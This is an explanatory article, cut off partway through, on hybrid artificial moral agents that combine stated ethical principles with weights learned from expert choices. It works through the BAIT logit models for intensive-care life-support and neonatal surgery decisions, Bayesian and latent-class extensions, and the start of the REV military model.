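# Hybrid artificial moral agents for high-stakes decision support: ethical principles combined with learned moral sensitivity

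## What a hybrid moral agent is

An artificial moral agent is a software system or robot designed to make or recommend moral decisions. The term implies neither consciousness nor responsibility. A hybrid artificial moral agent combines moral principles that its designers state explicitly with a component that learns from human judgements how much weight to give each consideration. The work belongs to machine ethics, a field shared by computer scientists and moral philosophers that has been small for most of its history. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases for machines with an ethical component, hybrid or otherwise, and found 48 that had been built or described in enough detail to build.

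### A decision about life support

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional 62-year-old patient, Hans, whose heart suddenly stops. Doctors restart it, but his brain has gone without oxygen and he is in a coma in intensive care. Over the next few days, tests point to severe brain damage. If he wakes at all, his doctors expect a prolonged disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. They and his family must choose between withdrawing treatment, after which he will die, and continuing it in the hope that he recovers, at the risk that he wakes to an unacceptable quality of life.

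Suppose the hospital wants software to help, and starts from a list of rules. For example, under the protocol for a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest, *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors may not withdraw treatment merely because they presume a poor outcome. They must wait for a formal assessment 72 hours or more into the trial. They may act sooner if they learn of an advance directive or an advanced illness that rules out further care, or if irreversible failure of several organs means that continuing is "considered unethical". That last clause sensibly leaves room for a clinician's judgment, but a program cannot apply it until someone defines "unethical", which is the question the hospital wanted help with. "Futile" is also hard to define, and Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to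 support the decision-making process* that it has no uniform definition. Yet doctors rely on the concept. Among 162 intensive care patients in *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment*, 46 met the doctors' criteria for withdrawal, mostly because the doctors foresaw a poor quality of life or judged treatment futile. A list also gives no answer when two of its rules conflict, unless someone has ranked them beforehand.

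A statistical model with no rules can predict which patients will do badly from past patients' records, but those records can be misleading. When a test points to a poor outcome, doctors often withdraw treatment, the patient dies, and the file shows a poor outcome whether or not the patient would have recovered. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for one established test of the brain's response to nerve stimulation. At that rate, the test wrongly flags about eight of every 100 patients who would recover with continued care. If doctors withdraw treatment from those eight and they die, all eight are recorded as correct predictions. A new model trained on those records will tend to flag similar patients, and a model that rightly predicted recovery for the eight would be marked wrong each time.

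The distortion can grow once a model is in use. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Recipients of stem-cell transplants might fall below that threshold. They would then stop receiving ECMO, their survival would worsen, and nobody would notice if improved machines could now save some of them. Training on doctors' past decisions instead of on outcomes avoids this problem, but the model then reproduces those decisions, including the doctors' bad habits.

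Even a perfect forecast of survival would not settle a decision about intensive care. *Medical futility and its challenges* argues that severity scores, which estimate survival, can inform the decision but should not determine it, because they omit what life after intensive care would be like and what patients and families want. Some families consider a one percent chance far better than none. Vergano, Craxì and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding doors at the bedside*, argue that clinical reasoning at the end of life is stronger when it combines biological knowledge with ethical commitments. A hybrid system is an attempt to do part of this in software.

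Such a domain is high-stakes partly because the harm is large and partly because nobody can undo it. Designers usually improve a tool by letting it err and correcting it, but here an error ends a life and may never be discovered. Time is also short. Hans's doctors have days, a surgeon offered a donor kidney has hours, and a military commander may have minutes. A person must also answer for the result. Mertens and colleagues do not regard an honest but mistaken prognosis as a moral failing, but they object when doctors fail to acknowledge that their own decision settled a previously uncertain outcome. Software cannot acknowledge this for them.

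### Agents and advisers

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, credits Colin Allen and colleagues with coining "artificial moral agent" in 2000 for systems that are sensitive to moral considerations in carrying out their tasks. Discussions of how much agency such a system needs usually start with the philosopher James Moor's classification in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). Any machine that does people good or harm has an ethical impact, even a watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design. Examples are a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near and a cash machine that pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about varied situations, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.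 A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things); the standard example is a normal adult human.

Moor recommended explicit agents as the goal for research, and hybrid systems are meant to reach it. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), he allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. A formula that adds up medical criteria without representing any principle probably belongs somewhere between the two.

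A more basic objection from Tolmeijer and colleagues is that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that one can doubt whether an autopilot is an agent of any kind. They prefer the term "ethical machine". They also quote a much stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, which requires a moral agent to make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules. Himma adds that meeting these conditions requires consciousness. In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen require only that a system regulate its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect. Moor defends the less strict standard by comparing ethics to chess, which a program can play well without any awareness of playing. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since everyone agrees on what winning at chess is. Moor partly concedes this when he discusses testing.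 Because people disagree about ethics, he would rather judge a machine by the justifications it can give than by how often its decisions match ours.

A machine's competence does not settle whether it should be allowed to decide. Moor observes that a robot might choose a woman's next meal very well, and she could still justifiably prefer to choose for herself. How sensitive a system is to moral considerations and how far it acts alone are therefore separate questions. An autopilot acts alone with almost no moral sensitivity, whereas a program that teaches medical ethics may have a good deal of it and only give advice. The systems of interest here are mostly advisers, but users can come to treat their advice as decisions. Wallach expected doctors to grow uneasy about ignoring a machine's advice where lawyers can later retrieve the computer's log, and he foresaw hospitals coming to rely on advisory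 tools as if they were the decision makers.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, take the advisory role as far as it will go. Their proposed software comes with no moral standard of its own. The user enters her values, or answers questions from which the software works them out; it then gathers the facts and ranks the options by how well each one meets her standard. Someone who cares about animal welfare would learn which nearby restaurant avoids factory-farmed meat. Every recommendation is therefore conditional: if these are your principles, this is what you ought to do. The model for it is the "ideal observer" of the philosopher Roderick Firth, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Giubilini and Savulescu drop Firth's further requirement that the verdict be independent of anyone's particular values.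 (They shorten the name to AMA, which elsewhere stands for artificial moral agent.)

The proposal respects the autonomy of a user who is choosing for herself. It suits a hospital less well, because the doctor uses the system and the patient, Hans, can no longer enter his values.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Tolmeijer and colleagues trace the field's basic division between top-down and bottom-up methods to *Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach. In a top-down approach, designers program moral principles or rules into the system directly. These may come from a whole theory, such as utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise overall well-being, or from a short code, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In a bottom-up approach, the system learns moral judgement from examples or feedback, much as a child might, or through simulated evolution.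 The rule list for Hans is top-down, and the outcome predictor is bottom-up.

Wallach lists difficulties with each approach. Designers who work top-down must find a way to resolve conflicts between rules, calculate consequences, and make sure the system has enough information to apply its principles. Bottom-up learning is slow, and it is unclear what target designers should set for it. Engineers seldom use only one method to build other complex machines. They analyse the system from the top down, assemble it from the bottom up, and adjust it when the result fails. A hybrid approach applies that practice to ethics, so that stated principles and learned components both shape the recommendation.

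### Principles that can be outweighed

A principle can share control with a learned component only if it can be overridden. The philosopher W. D. Ross described duties of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). They include keeping promises, repairing wrongs one has done, returning kindnesses, acting justly, helping others and not harming them. Ross called each duty prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. If I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident on the way, I should stop and help. The promise still counts for something, and I owe my friend an explanation. Ross thought the duty not to harm was generally stricter than the duty to help, but he gave no complete ranking or formula and left the final verdict to judgement of the particular case. A system that attaches one fixed number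 to each duty goes further than Ross did, and some philosophers deny that anyone can codify moral judgement in this way.

Medicine has a shorter list, known as principlism, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Its four principles are beneficence (doing the patient good), non-maleficence (not harming), respect for autonomy and justice. For Hans, beneficence favours continuing treatment if he has a real chance of recovery, while non-maleficence counts against prolonging a life of suffering. Respect for autonomy means following whatever he said he would want, and justice requires considering other patients who need the bed. All four principles are prima facie. Mertens and colleagues use these principles to reject the obvious remedy for misleading records, which is to keep treating patients with a credible poor prognosis just to see whether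 the prognosis was right. That would not benefit the patients and would arguably harm them. Both lists have been used in software. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, name four works that use Ross's duties and two that use the biomedical principles. But neither list contains any quantities. Principlism, for example, does not specify how severe a disability must be before it outweighs a small chance of recovery. A learned component is meant to fill that gap.

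### Two meanings of moral sensitivity

Descriptions of that learned component often use the term "moral sensitivity", which has an older meaning in psychology. James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. According to Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, Rest defined sensitivity as awareness of how one's actions affect others and of the responses available. *Assessing Ethical Skills* (2021) describes people with expert sensitivity as able to read a moral situation quickly and accurately. Some researchers count only the recognition of a moral issue as sensitivity, while others include an emotional response, as Rest did, or require that the person consider the issue important.

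In one test of moral sensitivity, dental students observe a dentist with a patient, take over the dentist's role and explain what they would do. Scorers then check whether the students noticed things such as the patient's ability to decide or to pay. In another test, viewers watched a news story about a hit-and-run accident and identified an average of 3.63 of its 11 ethical issues. Skill at noticing ethical issues correlates only loosely with skill at judging them, so someone may reason well about the issues she notices but still miss most of the issues in a case. Jordan reports a correlation of 0.51 between the dental test and a standard test of moral judgement among first-year students, and a statistically insignificant 0.24 among more senior students.

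In a model, moral sensitivity means how strongly the recommendation responds to each morally relevant feature. To measure it, change one feature, hold the others still, and record how far the output moves:

sensitivity to feature *i* = *p*(case with feature *i* one level higher) − *p*(original case)

where *p* is the probability of, say, a recommendation to withdraw treatment. To take invented numbers, if that probability rises from 40% to 65% when the patient's age goes from 55 to 70, the model's sensitivity to that step in age is 25 percentage points.

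A large number here does not show that the system can notice moral considerations itself. In the life-support model of Thoral and colleagues, doctors named the criteria and forms listed them, so the model weighs considerations that people have already found. Suppose Hans's daughter mentions that her brother is two days away and wants to say goodbye. A nurse would see that this bears on when to stop life support. If the form has no field for it, the recommendation cannot change, even if the model responds to small differences in age.

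### What "hybrid" covers

Writers use the word "hybrid" loosely. Zhong and colleagues admit that the line between bottom-up and hybrid depends on who draws it, and they classify a technique for learning explicit rules from examples as bottom-up. In *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, Seeamber and Badea (2023) use the word for a different design. They propose that a panel choose people of good character, that reviewers discard any of those people's actions that break set duties or have bad foreseeable consequences, and that the system learn from the rest. In this design, the principles filter the training data and need not appear in the finished system.

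Three designs are specific enough to examine in detail:

- People state the principles or considerations, and the system learns their weights. Hans's doctors might list age, expected disability and the patient's wishes, and their choices in many constructed cases would show how much each one counts.
- The system learns the rules themselves from cases that ethicists have judged. It might arrive at a rule that a doctor should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment only when the likely harm passes a certain level.
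- People put fixed rules around a learned part, which cannot override them. The software might never recommend withdrawal before the 72-hour assessment, whatever the learned score.

These designs behave differently when the human judgements in the data conflict with a principle. If the system learns only weights, the data can reduce a principle's influence almost to nothing, even though the principle is still listed. If the system learns the rule itself, the same judgements may change the rule, but an ethicist can read and dispute the result. Data cannot change a fixed rule, even if the rule is wrong.

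## Estimating how much each consideration counts from expert choices

Designers who want a system to learn only the weights infer them from experts' choices in constructed cases, because few doctors could say how many years of a patient's age should offset a damaged lung. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) introduced a medical version of this method, called Behavioural Artificial Intelligence Technology. It adapts the discrete choice experiment, which economists use to predict what consumers will buy or which treatment patients will prefer. The learned part is a logistic regression whose coefficients fit on one page. Two of the inventors co-founded Councyl, which sells the technology, and people connected with the company have co-written the technology's main medical studies.

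### From criteria to vignettes

The method starts with experts discussing which criteria matter. For the life-support model of Thoral and colleagues, six doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals (an academic centre and a large teaching hospital) met with two choice-modelling specialists several times between May 2022 and August 2023. They agreed on twelve criteria that might influence a doctor's decision whether to continue treatment, each with two to four levels. For example, the patient's age could be 40, 55, 70 or 85, and the expected physical disabilities could be possibly acceptable or most likely unacceptable to the patient or family.

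These levels combine into 124,416 different patients, far more than anyone could judge. A design program therefore picks a small set of combinations that lets researchers learn as much as possible about the weights from each answer. It spreads the levels evenly and keeps the criteria uncorrelated. In hospital records, old patients are often frail, which makes it hard to tell whether a doctor was reacting to age or to frailty. A designed set includes robust 85-year-olds and frail 40-year-olds so that the two effects can be separated.

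Developers also remove combinations that could not occur. In *Surgery or comfort care for neonates with surgical necrotizing enterocolitis*, for example, van Varsseveld, ten Broeke and colleagues (2023) excluded babies born at 24 weeks who weighed 1,500 grams.

In Amsterdam, the first vignettes told a story about each patient. In response to feedback from a trial run with 23 doctors, the developers replaced the stories with forms that list the criteria one by one.

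For the final experiment, Thoral and colleagues invited 75 clinicians, of whom 36 (48%) judged all 25 cases. Twenty-six were intensivists (qualified intensive care specialists) and ten were fellows (doctors still training in the specialty). In each case they chose to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it, which produced 900 choices in total.

### From choices to weights

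A logit model turns those choices into weights. It first gives each option a score, which economists call its utility:

*V*(option) = constant + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂

Here *x* is the patient's level on a criterion, counting from 0, and *w* is the weight of that criterion. Continuing and the one-week trial each have their own constant and their own twelve weights. Withdrawal always scores 0, because only the differences between scores matter. The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

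*P*(option) = exp(*V*(option)) / [exp(*V*(continue)) + exp(*V*(trial)) + exp(*V*(withdraw))]

The exponential function makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the three probabilities add up to one.

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) sets out the assumption about randomness behind this formula. An option's total appeal is its score plus a random term, which covers whatever the score leaves out, including facts that are not on the form, differences between people and inconsistency. If the random terms follow a certain skewed bell curve and people always pick the option with the greatest total appeal, their choices will follow the logit formula.

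The odds of continuing rather than withdrawing are *P*(continue)/*P*(withdraw), which simplifies to exp(*V*(continue)). Raising a criterion by one level therefore multiplies these odds by exp(*w*). The Amsterdam weight for age is −1.85, and exp(−1.85) is about 0.16, so the odds for a 70-year-old patient are about a sixth of those for an otherwise identical 55-year-old.

To find the weights, a program searches for the set that makes the doctors' actual choices as probable as possible. It grades each candidate set by its log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all 900 choices, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the doctor chose. A model that predicted every choice with certainty would get 0, and worse models get larger negative numbers. McFadden's rho-squared, named after the economist Daniel McFadden, compares the fitted model with one that knows nothing:

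ρ² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of the know-nothing model)

A baseline model that gives each of the three options a probability of one third has a log-likelihood of −989 over 900 choices. The fitted model reaches −716, so ρ² is about 0.28. A small penalty for each of the 26 estimated parameters lowers ρ² to 0.25, the value Thoral and colleagues report.

Van Varsseveld and colleagues note that a value between 0.2 and 0.4 conventionally indicates a good fit. It does not mean that the model predicts 25% of choices correctly or explains 25% of anything. A log-likelihood of −716 corresponds to a typical probability of 45% for the option the doctor chose, compared with 33% for blind guessing. This is a real improvement, but much of the doctors' behaviour remains unpredicted. The figure was also calculated from the same choices used to estimate the weights, so it does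 not measure how well the model would do on held-out cases.

Once the weights are estimated, software can apply them to a new patient. A doctor fills in the form and sees the predicted share of her peers who would choose each option, with colours showing the direction of each criterion's influence.

### A worked example: Hans

The table gives the Amsterdam weights. The last column describes Hans, with some invented details: he was fit before his heart stopped, he is not improving, he would need tube feeding, and his family believe he would find the expected disabilities unacceptable.

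| Criterion, with its levels from 0 upwards | Weight for continuing | Weight for one-week trial | Hans's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.28 | 3.55 | |
| Further stay in intensive care: weeks; months | −0.059 | −0.076 | 0 |
| Clinical situation: deteriorating; not improving | 1.25 | 0.282 | 1 |
| Age: 40; 55; 70; 85 | −1.85 | −0.971 | 1 or 2 |
| Frailty score at admission: 1–2; 3–4; 5–6 | −1.08 | −0.320 | 0 |
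| Life expectancy before admission: 6–12 months; 1–5 years; over 5 years | 0.487 | 0.341 | 2 |
| Burden of suffering: limited; severe | −1.14 | −0.391 | 0 |
| Expected heart impairment: four grades | −0.849 | −0.218 | 1 |
| Expected lung impairment: none; moderate; severe | −1.33 | −0.396 | 0 |
| Expected kidney impairment: none; pre-dialysis; dialysis | −0.379 | −0.224 | 0 |
| Expected neurological impairment: three grades | −0.700 | −0.259 | 2 |
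| Tube feeding: not needed; needed | −0.778 | −0.383 | 1 |
| Patient or family values: disabilities possibly acceptable; most likely unacceptable | −3.28 | −1.94 | 1 |

Hans is 62, an age that the vignettes do not include. If the doctor enters 55, the score for continuing is

7.28 + 1.25 − 1.85 + (2 × 0.487) − 0.849 − (2 × 0.700) − 0.778 − 3.28 = 1.347

The same sum for the one-week trial comes to 0.484, and withdrawal scores 0. The exponentials of these scores are 3.846, 1.623 and 1, which total 6.469. Dividing each by the total gives predicted shares of about 59% for continuing, 25% for a trial and 15% for withdrawal. If the doctor enters 70 instead, the shares become 27%, 28% and 45%, making withdrawal the most popular option. The model assumes that scores change linearly with age, so she could place Hans between the two levels, which gives 44%, 28% and 27%.

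The example also shows why a feature's weight differs from the prediction's sensitivity to that feature. Raising Hans's age from 55 to 70 lowers the predicted share for continuing by 32 percentage points. If he might accept the disabilities, the same change lowers it by 14 points, from 89% to 75%. The weight for age is −1.85 in both cases. A feature changes the prediction most when the case is close, and hardly at all when the other criteria have nearly settled it.

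### What the Amsterdam weights show

Thoral and colleagues ranked the criteria by the largest difference each could make, which is its weight multiplied by the number of steps between its lowest and highest levels. When continuing treatment is compared with withdrawing it, age ranks first at 3 × 1.85 = 5.55, followed by the values of the patient or family (3.28), expected lung impairment (2.66), expected heart impairment (2.55) and frailty (2.16). The ranking depends on the ranges the designers chose. Age ranks first partly because the patients' ages in the vignettes span 45 years. If the vignettes had covered only patients aged 55 and 70, age would have ranked fifth with the same weight per step.

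Some results surprised the developers. Frailty mattered less than they had expected, and they suggest that doctors may use frailty to decide whom to admit and age to decide how long to continue treatment. Expected neurological impairment had a fairly small effect, and they think doctors may rely on the patient's representatives to judge whether a neurological outcome is acceptable. In the planning sessions, doctors had said that the expected length of stay would influence them, but its weight was close to zero. The doctors may not trust such forecasts, or the forecast may have meant little on a form that gave no diagnosis. A list of rules based on what these doctors said would have included a criterion that they barely used when choosing.

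The two hospitals did not differ significantly. Intensivists and fellows differed significantly, but only on frailty after a correction for testing many criteria at once. One step up in frailty roughly halves the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing among intensivists (weight −0.70), but cuts them to about a twentieth among fellows (−3.08). The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only ten fellows. The fellows' weights are also larger than the intensivists' for most other criteria, which in a logit model may reflect more consistent choices rather than greater concern for each criterion.

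The model uses a straight line for the effect of age, which the developers knew was inaccurate. When they estimated a separate weight for each level, the effects of age, life expectancy, lung impairment and kidney impairment were all uneven. They kept the straight lines to make the model simple and easy to interpret. As a result, the step from age 40 to 55 counts as much as the step from 70 to 85, though the doctors' choices suggest otherwise.

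The set-up also limits the study, because all the patients were hypothetical and none had a named disease. The forms left out staffing, pressure on beds, religious beliefs and earlier conversations with the family, which can all affect real decisions. They also showed each patient at a single moment, whereas doctors on a ward reassess patients repeatedly. Thoral and colleagues also worry that displaying the majority's view could reinforce it. They note that in similar experiments members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did, and they recommend checking the model with the public and patient groups.

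### Surgery or comfort care for newborns

BAIT's earlier test case was necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies. When drugs and other support fail, a baby will die without surgery. Up to half of the babies who have surgery die around the time of the operation, and most survivors have lasting problems. Doctors must advise the parents whether to choose surgery or comfort care.

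ten Broeke and colleagues ran a pilot with 15 experts at one hospital, and van Varsseveld and colleagues then took the experiment to every Dutch centre that treats such babies. Of 109 invited experts, 62 (57%) took part, nearly all of them neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) or paediatric surgeons. Each judged 35 scenarios described by 14 factors. The first two were deliberately extreme, as a check on general expertise. The experts advised surgery in 59% of their answers.

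With only two options, the logit formula reduces to *P*(surgery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*V*)), where *V* is the constant, −6.18, plus the weighted sum. A positive weight raises the probability of surgery. The medical factors' levels run from worse to better prospects, and the levels for the parents' preferences run from favouring comfort care to favouring surgery.

| Factor | All experts | Neonatologists | Surgeons |
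|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis from brain ultrasound | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| Stability of circulation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Absence of other congenital disease | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Parents' preferences | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Birth weight | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Length of pregnancy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lung function | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| No oxygen shortage at birth | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
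| Oxygen level in the brain | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Course before the disease | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Days since birth | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Sex (girl) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Parents' estimated capacity to care for the child | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Growth since birth | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The prognosis from the brain scan had the largest effect on the experts' advice. Improving it from poor to good, a change of two steps, multiplied the odds of advising surgery by exp(2.80), or about 16. If the parents wanted surgery instead of comfort care, the odds rose less than fourfold. Sex, growth since birth and the parents' capacity to care for the child had no significant effect on the experts as a whole. The model's ρ² was 0.27, and its predicted share for surgery differed from the observed share by 5.8 percentage points on average. Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues later found in *Do Treatment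 Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?* (2025) that the model matched 80% of 40 real decisions, using a cut-off chosen on those same patients.

Surgeons advised operating slightly more often than neonatologists (62% of answers versus 57%) and gave more weight to the stability of the baby's circulation. Van Varsseveld and colleagues suggest that surgeons think more about whether the baby will survive the operation, whereas neonatologists think more about later disability. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The difference over circulation has a p-value of 0.008, but it was one of 14 factors on which the two specialties were compared. Even if the specialties did not differ on any factor, about one study in ten would find at least one p-value this low by chance.

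Among the four centres with the most participants, the share of answers favouring surgery ranged from 53% to 63%. Two of those centres had only seven participants each, so one or two people could account for much of the variation. The brain scan was the most important factor at all four, although birth weight was equally important at one. Experts' years of experience made little difference, except that those with 5 to 15 years gave the scan more weight than those with over 15.

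The pilot estimated a separate weight for each level of the parents' preferences. Moving from favouring comfort care to being in doubt added 1.73 to the score for surgery, but moving from doubt to favouring surgery added only another 0.43. These experts apparently treated the parents' opposition as a strong reason not to operate, and cared much less whether the parents favoured surgery or were unsure. That resembles a moral distinction between overriding a refusal and acting without firm support. The national model cannot show this distinction because it uses a single weight of 0.65 for both steps.

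### Representing disagreement

Suppose the software predicts that 59% of doctors would continue treating Hans. Every doctor might be torn and continue about six times in ten. Or 60% of doctors might each have a 95% chance of continuing and the other 40% a 5% chance, which gives the same predicted share (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59). A family would want to know which is true, because in the second case their father's treatment depends on who is on duty. The Amsterdam model cannot distinguish the two cases, because it fits one set of weights to all doctors and treats the remaining variation as noise.

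A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each person her own weights but assumes that members of a group resemble one another:

*w*(person) ~ Normal(*w*(group), Σ)

Each person's weights are a random draw from a bell curve centred on the group's average. The table of numbers Σ describes how much people differ on each weight and which weights tend to rise together. This assumption is a prior distribution, a statement of which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the person's choices. Bayes' rule then combines it with the evidence:

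plausibility of the weights after seeing the choices ∝ probability of the choices given the weights × prior plausibility

In an invented example, the group's average weight for frailty is −1, while one doctor's few choices suggest −3. If the two sources are equally precise, the model's estimate for her is −2, and it moves towards −3 as she judges more cases. The model can therefore give a sensible estimate for a doctor who has judged only a handful of cases, without assuming that she agrees with her colleagues.

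Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, tested such a model, originally built by Kim and colleagues, on data from a German driving simulator. In a series of virtual drives, 201 people had to steer into one of two lanes. The obstacles included a boy, an old man and a kneeling man, and sometimes the choice put the driver at risk. The hierarchical model predicted choices that were not used to fit it better than a model without the group structure, and better than one that gave every consideration equal weight.

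Sivill then used the prior to bring in ethical theory. After driving, participants had rated general statements, such as that protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others, on a scale from one to seven. Sivill treated these ratings as each person's deontological beliefs. (Deontology judges acts by duties and rules, and not only by their results.) The new prior placed the centre of the bell curve halfway between the group's average and the person's stated beliefs, φ:

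*w*(person) ~ Normal((*w*(group) + φ) / 2, Σ)

This version was the most accurate that Sivill tried, at 85.5% compared with 82% for the basic model. Its accuracy varied considerably with how the data were split, which suggests that some people act on their stated rules more than others do.

The improvement shows that people's stated moral views help to predict their choices. It does not show that deontology improves a model's moral judgement, because φ came from the participants and not from a theory. But a designer could set φ herself. If she believed that age should not count, she could give age a narrow prior centred on zero. Such a prior looks rather like one of Ross's prima facie duties, except that enough human choices to the contrary would outweigh it, whereas Ross thought that only a weightier duty in the case at hand could do so.

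Priors can also include unintended assumptions about people's moral views. The original model assumed that individuals cluster tightly around their group's average, and accuracy improved significantly when Sivill allowed them to differ more. How much people differ about right and wrong is a factual question, but a prior chosen for convenience can partly determine the estimate before any data are considered.

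Martinho and colleagues take another route, the latent class model. It assumes that the population contains a few groups with different weights, and estimates the size and weights of each group without being told who belongs to which. The probability of a choice is then an average over the classes:

*P*(option) = Σ *P*(class) × *P*(option, given the class)

Martinho and colleagues applied the method to 99 Dutch car commuters, who each voted for or against 16 transport schemes. The schemes raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The commuters fell into three classes. About 14% cared only about tax. About 65% wanted improvements on every count and cared most about injuries. The remaining 22% cared most about travel time, and deaths had no clear effect on their votes. A standard statistical criterion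 favoured four or more classes, but the researchers chose three because more would have been hard to interpret.

Their larger aim was to build a machine that is uncertain about morality. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right should score an action under each theory, and then average the scores according to her confidence in each. Martinho and colleagues replace confidence in a theory with the share of people in a class:

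*V*(action) = Σ *P*(class) × *V*(action, given the class)

This substitution is hard to defend as ethics. That 65% of commuters hold a view does not make it 65% likely to be right.

There is also a mathematical problem with averaging the classes' scores. Each score is a weighted sum, so their average is just another weighted sum. For car tax, the "morally uncertain" system ends up with the single weight 0.14 × (−2.56) + 0.65 × (−0.97) + 0.22 × (−1.02), or about −1.21, which averages out the disagreement between classes. This may explain why the three-class system and an ordinary one-class model ranked different policies higher in only 85 of the 5,000 random pairs that Martinho and colleagues generated. All 85 were close calls.

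The classes are more useful if the software keeps them separate. Suppose a scheme saves 20 minutes a day but causes 100 more serious injuries a year. Leaving out the constants, it scores +0.98 with the commuters who care most about time and −1.59 with the large class that cares most about injuries. A user who sees both scores learns who objects and why, which the average of −0.83 would hide. In a hospital, such a display could show Hans's family whether each doctor is torn or the doctors disagree with one another.

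Nobody in the BAIT studies has fitted such classes to intensive care doctors. Doing so would be difficult, because three classes with the Amsterdam criteria would require about 80 estimates from the choices of 36 people.

### Where the principles come in

Principles such as beneficence or autonomy enter the BAIT models mostly through decisions that people make before the fitting begins, and the models do not name them. The life-support model accounts for respect for autonomy because the doctors who met in Amsterdam put the patient's values on the list. It barely accounts for justice towards other patients, because pressure on beds is not on the form. The nearest criterion is the expected length of stay, which doctors said they use partly to think about resources, but its estimated weight was almost zero.

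Choosing which options to offer is also a moral decision. Dutch law lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile. Thoral and colleagues note that where law or religion forbids this, the experiment would need different options, such as whether to escalate treatment. Excluding combinations involved no ethical judgment in these studies. The developers removed patients who could not exist and kept every choice a doctor might make, including those an ethicist would condemn.

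The choice of experts matters as much as the choice of criteria. Ten Broeke and colleagues warn that any misjudgement in the experiment can carry over into real decisions if doctors defer to the software. They suggest selecting the experts carefully, using enough of them that no individual dominates, and perhaps letting them judge cases in pairs. They also distinguish guidelines, which state what a doctor should do, from BAIT, which predicts what a group of doctors would do, and they want hospitals to use both. Age is the most influential criterion in the life-support model because these doctors responded to it, and the method includes no step for judging whether they should have. A designer could remove age from the form, but doctors might then guess it from the patient's frailty and life expectancy.

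Adding up weights makes the moral assumption that enough of one consideration can always make up for a lack of another, which Sivill compares to utilitarianism. Many people do not reason this way about refusals of treatment. If Hans is 40 and would most likely find the expected disabilities unacceptable, the Amsterdam weights predict that 82% of doctors would continue treatment. For a 70-year-old in the same condition who might accept the disabilities, they predict 75%. The two-step difference in age outweighs the difference in the patients' own values, although a doctor who took autonomy seriously might refuse to make that trade at all. Choice modellers have developed alternatives that allow for taboo trade-offs, but the BAIT studies use the plain sum. Smeele and colleagues (2023), including Councyl co-founder Chorus, warn that discrete choice models of moral decisions will probably produce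 wrong results because they capture only some of the characteristics of moral decision-making.

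## Giving a system its principles and fitting their weights

Designers can write moral principles into a model's formula and use human judgements to set how much each one counts, whereas the BAIT models leave the principles unnamed. The Relative Ethical Violation model (REV) does this for military actions, and METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, does it for medical treatment. Both are early proofs of concept. REV's developers fitted it to six invented scenarios, and METHAD's had 69 cases.

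### Scoring military actions by the principles they break

Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, designed REV to show a commander which of two actions is ethically less bad. The model leaves out military effectiveness and logistics, which the commander has to weigh separately. For actions A and B, the formula is

Δ*V* = Σ [*v*(B, *j*) − *v*(A, *j*)] × *w*(*j*)

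Here *v* is the extent to which an action violates principle *j*, *w* is the weight of that principle, and the sum runs over all the principles. A positive total means that B is the worse action. But the published decision rule recommends B when the total is positive and A when it is negative, so a commander who followed it would always choose the worse action. The rule appears to be reversed, and the worked example below corrects it. The error is probably only in the article. If the software had contained it too, the fitting would have given the largest weight to the principle that experts least minded breaking. The largest weight went to the protection of civilians, which is unlikely to be that principle.

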